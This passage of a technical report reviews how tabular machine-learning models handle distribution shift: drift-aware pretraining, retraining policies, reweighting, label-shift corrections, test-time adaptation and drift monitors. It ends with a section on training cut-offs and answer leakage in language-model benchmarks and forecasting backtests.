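| Ordinary tables | 7 | +0.3 points |
| Images and text | 8 | −2.8 points |

The overall loss therefore comes entirely from the images and texts. Among the ordinary tables, only forest cover changed by more than about a point. In that dataset, the models trained on forests at 2,000 to 2,500 meters and predicted the type of forest above 3,000 meters. Accuracy rose from 6.9% to 10.6%, which is still worse than random guessing among the seven types. On the original elevations, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 77.7%.

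Only one dataset, a Portuguese bank's records of telephone sales calls, has a temporal split. The training data runs from May to August 2008 and the test data covers October and November. Lehman Brothers collapsed in between, deepening the financial crisis. Drift pretraining made practically no difference, as Drift-Resilient TabPFN's accuracy on the later calls was only 0.1 points higher than standard TabPFN's. A model could hardly have learned what would follow the collapse from four months of calls made before it.

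Nguyen and colleagues explain their results with a "no free lunch" argument: if a preference built into a model helps with one family of shifts, it must reduce accuracy on another. This is a good reason not to use a model built for gradual drift on sketches or data from a new hospital. It doesn't rule out a useful method for drift, because the shifts that occur in practice are only a small part of all possible shifts. If salaries and prices usually rise gradually, a model designed for gradual rises can be more accurate on average and do worse only in unusual years.

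### Newer synthetic training data

In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) build other kinds of shift into pretraining by generating synthetic tables whose test rows differ from the training rows. In some tables, features that predict the label well in the training rows become uninformative or misleading in the test rows. Others have seasonal cycles, or sudden changes in some columns partway through.

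To measure the effect, the researchers trained the same small version of TabPFN on different mixtures of synthetic data, with 40,000 tables each time. They scored each trained model by AUC on two collections of real datasets.

| Synthetic training data | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic causal models | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Basic causal models, with shifts | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| More varied causal models | 0.832 | 0.831 |
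| More varied causal models, with shifts | 0.819 | 0.806 |

Adding shifts to the training data improved the model when the data were otherwise simple and made it worse when they were already varied. Perhaps the shifts helped in the first case only because they added variety. In the second, they may have used up part of a small training budget that the model needed for ordinary tables. Bouadi and colleagues describe the shifts as a separate, complementary source of improvement, but the last two rows of the table contradict this for ordinary benchmarks. The researchers point out that these benchmarks don't fully capture shifted test data, where they expect the benefit to be greatest. Their results therefore show that adding shifts can lower AUC by up to 0.025, but not how much, if at all, it helps when data drift.

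*TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on synthetic tables, half of which mix rows from up to four related sources. The sources differ in their mix of labels or features, or in how some of the features are generated. The model had the best average rank on all six classification collections and all five regression collections tested.

TAFFY trains a model on synthetic tables that combine several populations, as a hospital group's pooled records do. This could help with a long history in which old and new patterns both appear, but it does not prepare the model for the future in the way that Drift-Resilient TabPFN does. The populations have no order, the model receives no date, and it never has to predict for a population without labeled rows. TAFFY also changes the network's design, so its good ranks aren't due to the synthetic data alone.

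*CaDrift* (2026) comes closer to the original idea. It generates tables whose consecutive rows depend on one another and whose relations can change suddenly, gradually or in recurring phases. Its authors suggest using these tables to pretrain foundation models for data that change over time, but leave this for future work.

### How far can a model extrapolate?

Every method that prepares for drift without data from the future has to assume that some pattern continues. A repeated cycle is the safest pattern to assume, because the training data contain earlier examples of it. Trends are riskier. Suppose the default rate was 20%, 24% and 28% in the last three years. A model that continues the trend predicts 32%, one that relies on the latest year predicts 28%, and one that pools all three years predicts 24%. These three years of data can't establish which model will be best. Continuing the trend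 is best if next year's rate is 32%, but if the rate falls back to 24%, that model is off by 8 points and the pooled model is exactly right.

Shah and Burghardt's own method makes this choice explicit. It works with many kinds of model, including logistic regression and boosted trees. They first train one model on all the old data, then a separate version for each past period, and record how each version's parameters differ from those of the pooled model. They summarize these differences as a few main trends and project each one h periods ahead:

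forecast = ℓ + s/(1 + λ) × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

Here ℓ is the trend's latest level, s is its change per period, and λ reduces that change if the data are noisy. The damping factor φ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, each further step is smaller than the one before. The method multiplies the forecast by a number α between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the pooled model's parameters.

For example, a credit model's weight on low income might be 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 in four successive periods and 1.3 in the pooled model. The latest difference from the pooled weight is 0.3, and it grows by 0.2 per period. A plain trend (φ = 1, λ = 0) gives a difference of 0.7 two periods ahead, so the predicted weight is 2.0. With φ = 0.7, the difference is 0.3 + 0.2 × (0.7 + 0.49) ≈ 0.54. If α is ½, only half of that is added to the pooled weight, which gives about 1.57. This is slightly below the latest weight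 of 1.6, so a cautious forecast can predict no further increase.

This caution is necessary because the plain trend overshot the parameters of later periods in both examples that Shah and Burghardt plotted, one synthetic and one real, and by more on the real data. Their method therefore tunes φ, λ and α by forecasting the last few training periods, whose labels are already known. Tuning can set α to 0, which leaves the pooled model unchanged.

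On 18 datasets, the projection raised average AUC by 0.030 for logistic regression, 0.028 for XGBoost, 0.015 for an MLP and 0.005 for TabPFN. The largest gains were on synthetic data, where the relation between features and label changes on a fixed schedule. The projection lowered logistic regression's AUC by 0.017 to 0.028 on real data for electricity prices, house sales and urban traffic, even though the method could leave the model unchanged. A projection that worked in the last few training periods can still fail in the next one. On the 15 real datasets, the best version of the method had an average AUC of 0.795, slightly below the 0.800 for ordinary TabPFN with the date as a feature.

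Some of the most damaging shifts in real records followed no trend in the earlier data. Most of the shifts that Ji and colleagues found in insurance claims came with the pandemic, and incomplete records caused the kidney registry's worst year. Preparation can at best help with gradual change, such as inflation, and regular retraining already removes much of that problem. Preparation is most useful where new labels arrive late or retraining is impractical, as on payment terminals with little computing power.

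The evidence is also limited. The results for date encoding and modulation come from the two researchers who invented both methods and tested them on TabReD's eight datasets. As researchers keep developing methods on the same eight test periods, a small gain becomes more likely to reflect those periods and not recur in others. Drift-Resilient TabPFN's clearest success is on synthetic data, and its AUC advantage on real data is too small to distinguish from chance.

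A firm can still try the simpler methods on its own past data. It could train two models on data up to two years ago, one with an encoded date and one without. It could then compare them on the following year and repeat the comparison for the year after that. If the date helps in both years, it is probably worth keeping. If it helps in only one, the firm's data do not drift regularly enough for the model to anticipate the next change.

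## What can be done once shifted data start to arrive?

Preparing a model in advance requires guessing how the data will change. Once new data arrive, a firm can measure the change, but the features usually come long before the labels. The firm can retrain its model when it has new labels. Until then, it has to assume that some part of the relation between features and label has stayed the same.

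### Retraining on new labels

A firm that retrains a model has to choose which rows to use. Suppose a lender grants 100 loans a month to low-income borrowers, their default rate jumped from 20% to 36% three months ago, and all the outcomes are already known. A model trained on the last 12 months predicts 24%, which is 12 points too low. A model trained on the last three months gets the rate right on average, but with only 300 loans its estimate has a standard error of about 3 points. If the rate had stayed at 20%, the 12-month window would have been better, with a standard error of about 1 point instead of 2.

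The firm also has to choose whether to retrain on a schedule or when a trigger fires. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared a fixed schedule with two triggers. One fires when the average error over recent rows passes a threshold. The other, ADWIN, splits the recent record of errors in two at different points and fires when the two parts differ by more than chance would explain.

In the main simulation, a linear model processed 10,000 rows and could be retrained at most 5, 10 or 20 times. Halfway through, the relation between features and label changed suddenly, changed gradually, or began to switch back and forth every 1,000 rows. The table shows accuracy after the change.

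| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule won clearly under sudden and gradual change. The triggers' lead in the last column could be chance.

The error-threshold policy often used up its budget before anything had changed. The model's normal error was about 24%, and the threshold was 27% over a window of 200 rows. An average over that many rows has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance alone could easily trigger retraining. With fast retraining and a sudden change, the policy retrained 11.7 times on average before the change and never after it. The experiment therefore partly tests one sensitive threshold, although Dasari had picked it from five candidates. ADWIN triggered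 retraining too rarely, and under gradual change it used only 30% of its budget.

Slow retraining can also leave part of a retraining budget unused. In one setting, the system was scheduled to retrain every 500 rows, but 520 rows arrived in the time it took to train and deploy a model. The system could not start another retraining during that time, so it skipped every other scheduled one.

The differences between policies almost disappeared when the model also made a small update after every row. On the simulated data, it then reached 77% accuracy without full retraining, compared with 66% for the schedule alone. These updates need each label immediately after the prediction, so a lender couldn't use them. Dasari also tested network traffic and real loans, where the schedule again had the best average among models without such updates. Part of the drift in those data was artificial, however,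 so the results don't show how fast a real credit model decays.

A more sophisticated trigger for retraining may still be worthwhile. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tests a policy that learns when to retrain, with events in their original order and labels that arrive late. It reports better results than simple rules, including a fixed schedule that retrains the same number of times. Matching the number makes the comparison fairer, because a policy that retrains more often has an advantage.

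Retraining also has to be worth its cost, an idea that *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) traces to 2015 work by Žliobaitė and colleagues. If retraining costs $3,000 and the new model would save $200 a day, it pays for itself after 15 days, so a firm already scheduled to retrain in ten days should wait. The 2026 paper adds two other responses, alerting a person or returning to an earlier version of the model. For example, if a clinic's software starts recording weights in pounds instead of kilograms, someone should fix the software before any model is trained on the new records.

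### Refreshing a foundation model's rows

A firm can update a tabular foundation model by replacing old rows in its context with new ones. But a large context takes time to process, and more rows do not always help.

Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Adaptation for In-Context Learning on Data Streams*, propose SAIL, which refreshes the context only when it seems out of date. Between refreshes, the model reuses stored calculations from the old context. SAIL groups similar rows of each class into small clusters, whose weights fade unless new rows join them. It refreshes the context when the balance between clusters changes or when ADWIN detects a change in the model's errors. To keep the new context small, it takes one real row from each of the most recently updated clusters and gives each class a share that matches its recent weight.

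The clusters are meant to reveal a change before the model's errors do. But SAIL can't assign a row to a cluster without its label, so both warnings are delayed when labels arrive late. Neves and colleagues selected 12 test streams from 80 candidates for clear drift or for batches that were poor training data for the next batch, so the results can't show how much an ordinary table would benefit.

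Firms can also adjust the foundation model itself. In *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026) trained about 13,000 of TabPFN-3's 58 million parameters on each new table. This took 6.6 GPU-hours for the whole TabArena benchmark and raised the model's Elo rating by 26 points, equivalent to beating the original model about 54% of the time. Combining this with a selection from 96 versions of the model's settings raised the rating by 93 points, or about 63% of the time, but took 253 GPU-hours. These figures show how much computing the methods need but not whether they help under drift, because TabArena is an i.i.d. benchmark. Adding rows that the model had labeled itself brought no consistent improvement.

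### Giving old rows new weights

Without new labels, a firm can still see how its mix of cases has changed. Importance weighting gives each old row a weight equal to how much more common such rows have become:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

If p(y|x) has stayed the same, the weighted average loss on old labeled rows equals the expected loss on new ones. Suppose a lender expands into the countryside:

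| Borrowers | Old share | New share | Weight | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | 10% |
| Country | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30% |

The model's error on the old mix is 14%. With the weights, it is 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 20%, the correct figure for the new mix. The lender can calculate this before any of the new loans mature.

The lender can use the same weights in training, so that errors on rural borrowers count for more. This helps a simple model that cannot fit both groups well, but it will barely change a flexible model that already predicts well for each group.

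With more features, the lender can train a classifier to tell new rows from old ones. If the classifier gives a row a probability c of being new, the row's weight is c/(1 − c) times the number of old rows, divided by the number of new ones.

Large weights make the result less reliable. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In this example, 1,000 old rows are equivalent to about 640 equally weighted ones. If only 1% of the old borrowers had been rural, they would be equivalent to about 40. If none had been, weighting could not help, because the old data would contain nothing about rural borrowers.

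Importance weighting also fails if p(y|x), the relation between features and outcome, changes. If rural borrowers start to default for different reasons and the error on them rises to 40%, the true overall error is 25%, but the weighted estimate is still 20%. This is a serious limitation for tabular data, because changes in p(y|x) caused most of the large performance losses in the WhyShift benchmark.

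### Correcting for a new label frequency

Under label shift, for example when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change, a clinic can correct each predicted risk with Bayes' rule. For a predicted probability p, an old prevalence π and a new prevalence π′, the corrected probability is

p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

Suppose the prevalence rises from 10% to 30% and the model predicts a 20% risk for a patient. Then p(π′/π) = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π) = 0.8 × 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.62. The corrected risk is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.62), or about 49%.

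The clinic first has to estimate the new prevalence. One established method uses the model's known error rates. Suppose the model flags 70% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. At the old prevalence, it flagged 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16% of all patients. If it now flags 28%, then

π′ = (0.28 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.30

Another common method alternates between correcting the predictions and re-estimating the prevalence from them. Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, instead update the estimate after each new case. They report better results than alternating methods, but on two image collections, not on tabular data.

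All of these methods can go badly wrong under other shifts. If the disease becomes more common among patients with the same recorded features, the model still flags 16% of patients and the estimated prevalence stays at 10%, whatever the true prevalence is.

Covariate shift causes the opposite error. In the loan example at the start of the report, the lender moved into poorer districts and its share of low-income borrowers rose from 37.5% to 75%. In the training year, 75% of defaulters and a third of repayers had low incomes. A label-shift correction solves for the mix of defaulters and repayers that would make 75% of borrowers low-income. That mix contains only defaulters, so the correction would estimate a default rate of 100%. The true rate was 16%, which the uncorrected model had predicted exactly.

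When label shift is the right assumption, even a simple correction can help a lot. In *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026) gave TabPFN-2.5 training tables in which 5% to 30% of the rows belonged to the rare class, then tested it on data with equal numbers of both classes. They counted a case as positive when its predicted probability exceeded the rare class's share of the training rows, rather than the usual 50%. This is equivalent to correcting every probability for a new prevalence of 50%.

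| Method | Average accuracy over the two classes |
|---|---|
| No correction | 71.0% |
| Lower threshold | 79.3% |
| Fewer rows of the common class | 77.9% |
| Repeated rows of the rare class | 62.1% |

These are averages over 11 datasets, and the conditions were ideal. The researchers knew the new class frequencies, and they created the shift by resampling, which does not change what the cases in each class look like. A clinic does not know the new frequencies and cannot assume that the cases in each class still look the same.

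In *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose DistPFN, a method designed to avoid estimating the new class frequencies. It reduces the influence of the training frequencies on each prediction and gives more weight to what the model predicts for that row. They report substantial gains under label shift for several TabPFN-based models on more than 250 datasets, and little harm when there is no label shift.

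In slides on DistPFN, Lee explains that it adjusts each row using only that row's prediction. A single prediction can't show whether a disease has become more or less common elsewhere, so DistPFN doesn't measure the shift and would make the same adjustment in both cases. It may still be a good way to correct a model that favors the common class too much.

### Test-time adaptation for tables

Test-time adaptation uses the unlabeled inputs a model receives after deployment to change the model or its predictions. Much of this work began with images. One common approach is entropy minimization, which updates the model to make it more certain about the new inputs (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*). This makes sense if inputs with the same label form clusters, because a more certain model then draws its boundary through the gaps between the clusters.

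Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *AdapTable*, argue that tables often lack such clusters. Two patients with the same cholesterol, blood pressure and age can have different outcomes because of something the table leaves out. On six TableShift tasks, most adaptation methods designed for images left an MLP's performance unchanged or made it worse. On the voting task, the MLP's average accuracy over the two classes was 76.5% without adaptation. TENT, which minimizes entropy, lowered this to 74.0%, and LAME lowered it to 54.6%.

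AdapTable leaves the model's parameters alone and corrects its output. A small additional network looks at how the columns have shifted and adjusts how confident each prediction should be. AdapTable then estimates the label frequencies in the current batch, partly from earlier batches, and applies a label-shift correction. To be cautious, it averages the corrected and uncorrected probabilities. It also works with boosted trees:

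| Task | CatBoost, average accuracy over classes | With AdapTable | CatBoost, macro-F1 | With AdapTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 65.4 | 65.5 | 51.7 | 65.4 |
| Voting | 80.4 | 79.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 |
| Hospital readmission | 63.4 | 65.4 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 81.4 | 82.6 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| High blood lead | 50.0 | 62.8 | 47.9 | 61.7 |
| Diabetes | 65.0 | 74.2 | 59.3 | 62.5 |

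Macro-F1 improved on every task, but on the blood-lead task, a lower decision threshold could have produced some of the same gain without any information about the new population. CatBoost's average accuracy on that task was exactly 50%, which suggests that it predicted the same label for every child, presumably because high blood lead is rare.

Some users also can't provide the old label frequencies. For example, a hospital that buys a finished model may never see its training data. *Prior-free Tabular Test-time Adaptation* addresses this case by estimating how the label frequencies differ between the old and new data and aligning the features at the same time.

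Adaptation is especially risky when a model has to detect unusual cases. If a fraud detector learns from all new payments as though they were normal, it may learn to accept a new kind of fraud. In *When Normality Shifts*, Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) therefore let their detector learn normal behavior only from new rows it classifies as clearly normal, and restrict what it can learn from suspicious rows. They tested it on 15 datasets with artificial shifts. Fraudulent payments that look normal could still get through this filter.

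None of these methods can learn a new relation between features and label from the features alone.

### Adapting to the test rows in competitions

In many Kaggle competitions, participants receive the features of all test rows, and only the labels stay hidden. In *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a leading solution for each of ten competitions. Six of these solutions used the test rows to construct features. For example, a participant might count how often each customer code appears in the training and test data combined.

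Tschalzev and colleagues ran the same solutions with and without this use of the test rows. They scored each model by the share of competitors it would have beaten. The table shows their best single model for four of the six competitions.

| Competition | Features built from training rows | Test rows used as well |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon employee access | 93.7% | 99.1% |
| Otto product classification | 87.1% | 92.3% |
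| Santander customer transactions | 96.2% | 99.2% |
| IEEE-CIS fraud detection | 98.8% | 99.2% |

Using the test rows improved the best single model in all six competitions. In three of them, no model reached the top 1% without the test rows. But near the top of a leaderboard, a tiny gain in accuracy can move a model past many competitors.

Tschalzev and colleagues take the gains as evidence of distribution shift, since most of the datasets were probably collected over time. But extra unlabeled rows can help without any shift, because a count based on 400,000 rows is more precise than one based on 200,000, even if all the rows come from the same distribution.

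Whether a real user would have this information depends on the task. A charity that scores its whole mailing list once a month has every row before predicting anything, so it can count values across the list. A bank that has to approve a card payment within a second can't know how often that card will appear later in the month. For the bank, a competition score that relies on such counts is too optimistic, even if nobody has seen the test labels. Tschalzev and colleagues acknowledge that the setup can be unrealistic but point out that some applications do have unlabeled test data.

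### Monitoring without labels

A firm that can't correct its model may still want a warning that something is wrong. The simplest monitor compares the new inputs with the old ones, but many input changes don't make the model perform worse. Suppose the average age of a bank's customers rises from 41.0 to 41.2, and the standard deviation is 12 years. With 100,000 customers in each period, this difference is almost four times its standard error. A statistical test will detect a change, although the model probably works as well as before.

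While choosing datasets, Dasari found that 190 of the 428 features in the IEEE-CIS fraud data had clearly shifted by the second half, but the model showed no consistent loss of performance.

Nguyen and colleagues designed a monitor called CALD to detect harmful shifts in particular. It needs some labeled rows from the old population that are not in the foundation model's context, which they call the anchor set. When a batch of new rows arrives, Nguyen and colleagues proceed as follows:

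1. They record the model's predictions for the new rows.
2. They briefly train the last part of the network to do two things at once: predict the anchor labels correctly and contradict its own recorded predictions for the new rows.
3. They measure the loss on the anchor set and discard the changes to the network.

If the new rows resemble the anchor rows, the network can't easily contradict its earlier predictions on the new rows while staying right about the anchor rows, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows are very different, the network can do both, and the anchor loss falls. The researchers therefore treat an unusually low anchor loss as a sign of shift. To set the threshold, they first run the procedure on 50 batches from the old population and take the 5th percentile of those losses.

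They tested CALD with TabPFN and TabICL against 15 other monitors on 14 datasets. Seven had harmful shifts, which they defined as a loss of more than 4.8 points of accuracy. A good monitor raises an alarm for these but not for the other seven. The table shows the published results averaged over each set of seven.

| Monitor | Alarm when the shift is harmful | Silence when it is not |
|---|---|---|
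| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Model's confidence in its predictions | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth (based on the network's gradients) | 76% | 64% |
| D-MMD (test for any change in distribution) | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICL had the best balance between detecting harmful shifts and avoiding false alarms, but simply monitoring the model's confidence detected harmful shifts just as often and raised only somewhat more false alarms. With TabPFN, CALD missed most of the harmful shifts in two datasets, one of hospital images and one of bird photographs.

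Some of the false alarms are also debatable. CALD raised an alarm almost every time on the Portuguese bank's later sales calls. The study counts these alarms as false because accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, but the bank might have wanted to know about a drop of that size.

### What CALD's guarantees cover

CALD comes with a limit on false alarms. With K calibration batches and a chosen rate α, the probability of an alarm on unshifted data is at most

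α + 1/(K + 1)

With α = 5% and K = 50, this limit is about 7%. A hospital that ran the test every day could therefore get up to about 25 false alarms a year without any shift. The limit doesn't cover harmless shifts, which caused the false alarms in the table. It also holds only if a normal batch is a random sample from the old population. Real batches may not be, for example because Monday's patients differ from Saturday's.

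In the main results, the researchers chose the learning rate for each dataset partly by using data they knew to be shifted. The limit on false alarms does not apply to that procedure, and a hospital couldn't copy it. They report that a fixed learning rate detected shifts about as well on average, with false-alarm rates close to the limit.

A separate theorem shows that the anchor loss should be lower under shift, but only when the new inputs are extremely different from the old ones. The theorem's basic mechanism appeared on nine of the ten datasets the researchers checked, but its condition held on none of them. The evidence that CALD detects moderate shifts is therefore experimental.

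Nguyen and colleagues also prove that no monitor of this kind can perfectly separate harmful from harmless shifts. A model's accuracy falls only if it receives more of the kinds of cases it gets wrong, and the monitor can't identify those cases without labels. The paper places pure label shift and concept shift outside CALD's scope, so a lender that uses it still has to watch for missed payments.

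### Testing a method that adapts

A fair test replays past data in order and delays the labels, as in the phone company's schedule earlier. It also gives the method rows in the same groups as they would arrive in practice. A correction that estimates label frequencies from a batch of 1,000 rows is no use to a clinic that sees 20 patients a day and needs each prediction immediately.

The most important comparison is with plain retraining. AdapTable's main results compare it with models trained only on the old population and with other adaptation methods. They show whether adaptation is better than doing nothing, but most firms eventually get labels and retrain anyway. A lender with a six-month label delay could compare three options over several years:

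| Option | Labels used for loans granted in July | Other data used |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | Those from the original training data | None |
| Retrain every month | Loans granted up to January | None |
| Retrain every month and adapt | Loans granted up to January | Features of applications from February up to the current one |

The difference between the results of the last two options is the effect of adaptation. The lender should choose the settings for both using earlier years and retrain both the same number of times. It should also evaluate quiet periods separately, since a correction that helps in a recession may do harm between recessions.

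### Guidance for banks and medical devices

Regulators ask for similar checks. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They asked banks to keep monitoring models in use and to compare forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers had not used. They recommended early-warning measures that start soon after launch for models whose outcomes take years to arrive. They also asked banks that adjust a model to test the original and adjusted versions against the same outcomes, much like the comparison above. Regulators revise their guidance, and firms have to follow the version in force.

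In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, developers should keep training and test data independent, taking account of shared patients and sites. In practice this calls for a grouped split. Developers should also monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining. In December 2024 the FDA published final guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices. A manufacturer can describe in advance how it plans to change a model, how it will test each new version and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, including retraining on new data, without a new application each time.

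## Does the same problem affect tests of language models?

A large language model is trained on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Most developers of leading models don't publish that collection, so testers can't compare new requests with the training distribution. A random split of a table at least keeps the test rows out of training, but a language model's training text may include the test questions and their answers.

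Developers usually publish a training cut-off, the date at which a model's training data end. A model that can't search the web can't have read anything that appeared later, so comparing its scores on questions from before and after the cut-off resembles a temporal split. The dividing line is less exact, though, because developers usually give only the month, and sometimes only the year.

### Scores on either side of the cut-off

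*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models on forecasting questions. Every model with enough questions from before its cut-off was more accurate on those than on later ones. The gap ranged from 5 percentage points (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 26 (Claude Sonnet). The models' ranking on all 208 questions also differed from their ranking on 94 clean questions, with a rank correlation of only 0.53. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, since an accuracy of 70% on 94 questions has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points.

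*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline in models' scores on recent exams. Several models did about as well on the 2025 exams as on those from 2020–2024.

Whether models do worse on material published after their training cut-offs can depend on how researchers write the questions. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cut-offs than on questions from earlier papers. The researchers then blanked out terms in abstracts and asked models to fill them in. Accuracy fell after the cut-off by 3.5 to 5.3 points on abstracts from an earlier benchmark, and by 0.7 to 2.3 points on the researchers' own set of papers. The smaller drop could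 be due to chance, because that test had only about 2,000 blanks.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models recall a copied sentence but not a question rewritten from it. They tested this on OLMo 2, a model with public training data, using 40 papers from those data. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects an answer, ranked the source paper first among 10,000 documents for 31 of the 40 fill-in questions, but for only 7 of the rewritten questions. A model can therefore have read the source of a test and still show no drop in accuracy on material published after its training cut-off.

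### Dated and renewed benchmarks

Some benchmarks record a date for every item. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems with their release dates, so a tester can score each model only on problems released after the model's training cut-off. ForecastBench takes questions from forecasting sites and saves models' forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes.

New test items stay clean only until a developer trains a model on them, and each later training cut-off leaves fewer clean ones. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* had to collect 46 extra questions to reach 94 clean ones. Scores from different periods are also hard to compare because the items may differ in difficulty. The fairest comparison tests all models on the same items, dated after the latest of their cut-offs.

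### Memory, difficulty or drift?

A drop in a language model's score on items from after its training cut-off has at least three possible causes. The model may have memorised answers to older items, the newer items may be harder, or the world may have changed since training. The last is real drift, as when a model names an official who has since left office. Drift also affects users, whereas memorised answers only make the test score misleading.

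Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that a pattern testers usually take as a sign of memorised answers can appear without memorisation. They scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cut-off, then compared the earlier half of the questions with the later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, though none of the models could have read the answers. They attribute the difference to recency, because a model legitimately knows more about events close to its cut-off, and cite 2021 work by Lazaridou and colleagues on how language models' knowledge goes out of date.

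To tell the causes apart, a tester can add a second model with a very different cut-off and score both on the same dated items. In this invented example, the tested model's data end on 30 June and the comparison model's data end a year earlier:

| Accuracy (%) | April | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 70 | 69 | 68 | 55 | 54 | 53 |
| Comparison model | 60 | 60 | 60 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
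| Lead of tested model | 10 | 9 | 8 | −2 | −3 | −4 |

The tested model's average falls by 15 points, from 69% to 54%. The comparison model has seen none of the items, and its average falls by 3 points, which suggests that the later items are harder. The tested model's lead also shrinks by 1 point a month both before and after the cut-off, which looks like drift. This accounts for another 3 points over the three months between the midpoints of the two periods. If nothing but this trend had changed the lead, it would have been 7 points in July, but it was −2. Memorised answers are the most likely explanation for the 9-point difference, because neither difficulty nor drift should suddenly lower one model's score on the day its training data end.

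The 9-point figure is more certain than the split of the other 6 points. The comparison model's knowledge is also becoming outdated, so part of its 3-point fall may be drift. Human contestants' success rates on the same problems would give a separate measure of difficulty.

Zhang and Stadie ran this kind of test on LiveCodeBench, using models with 2025 cut-offs for comparison. GPT-4o's relative score dropped by 9.0 points at its October 2023 cut-off, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points at its April 2024 cut-off. Neither model showed a significant drop at any other date tested.

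Zhang and colleagues also found evidence of memorization on the same benchmark. They had a model reword 400 of the problems without changing the solutions, and the clear drop in performance after the cut-off disappeared for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer problems were just harder, the drop should have remained, unless rewording changed the difficulty of old and new problems by different amounts.

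### Forecasting events that have already happened

Testing a model on real forecasts can take months or years because the tester has to wait for the outcomes. Many researchers therefore use backtests, in which a model forecasts a past event as if from a date before it happened. Information from after that date can enter a backtest in several ways.

A language model's training data may contain the outcome it is asked to predict. A model with a 2025 cut-off may have been trained on the result of a 2024 election, even if the prompt tells it to answer as of 2023. This is the same fault as temporal leakage in tabular data, except that the tester can't remove the leaked data.

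Search can leak outcomes too, even when the tester restricts it to older pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020. One result explained how the Electoral College works, which is relevant to that query only because of the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a tester collects questions that people asked in 2023 and keeps only those whose answers are now known. "Will this company go bankrupt by 2035?" stays in the set only if the company has already gone bankrupt, so a model could learn to answer yes to every question with a distant deadline.

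Even a faint memory can improve a score considerably. Researchers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory pulls a model's honest forecast p part of the way, w, towards the outcome y:

forecast = (1 − w) p + w y

If memory of the outcome y moves a model's forecast a fraction w of the way from p to y, the squared error shrinks from (p − y)² to (1 − w)² (p − y)². For example, if a model without that memory would have given an event a 40% chance and the event happened, its Brier score would be 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score drops by three quarters, to 0.09. The gain is largest when the forecast without memory would have been furthest from the outcome.

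To check this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on nearly the same text. One copy's text included invented news reports that stated the outcomes of forecasting questions, and the other's included the same reports without the outcomes. A single report per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 reports by about 0.04 and 64 reports by 0.063. Scores did not improve on questions without reports. The formula predicted the gains fairly well, although it overestimated them on the hardest questions. The largest gap in Brier score among the five leading models that could not have seen any answers was 0.061, so the effect of recency can look as large as that of heavy leakage.

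Zhang and Stadie also proved that a backtest's scores alone can't show how much it leaks. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 on old questions, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1, and more questions do not narrow that range. The tester needs outside information, such as a known cut-off or a comparison model.

Such comparisons showed no significant drop at the cut-offs of four leading models. But the test could reliably detect only effects of 0.05 to 0.11, and 16 reports per question had produced a gain of about 0.04. The test could therefore have missed a good deal of leakage.

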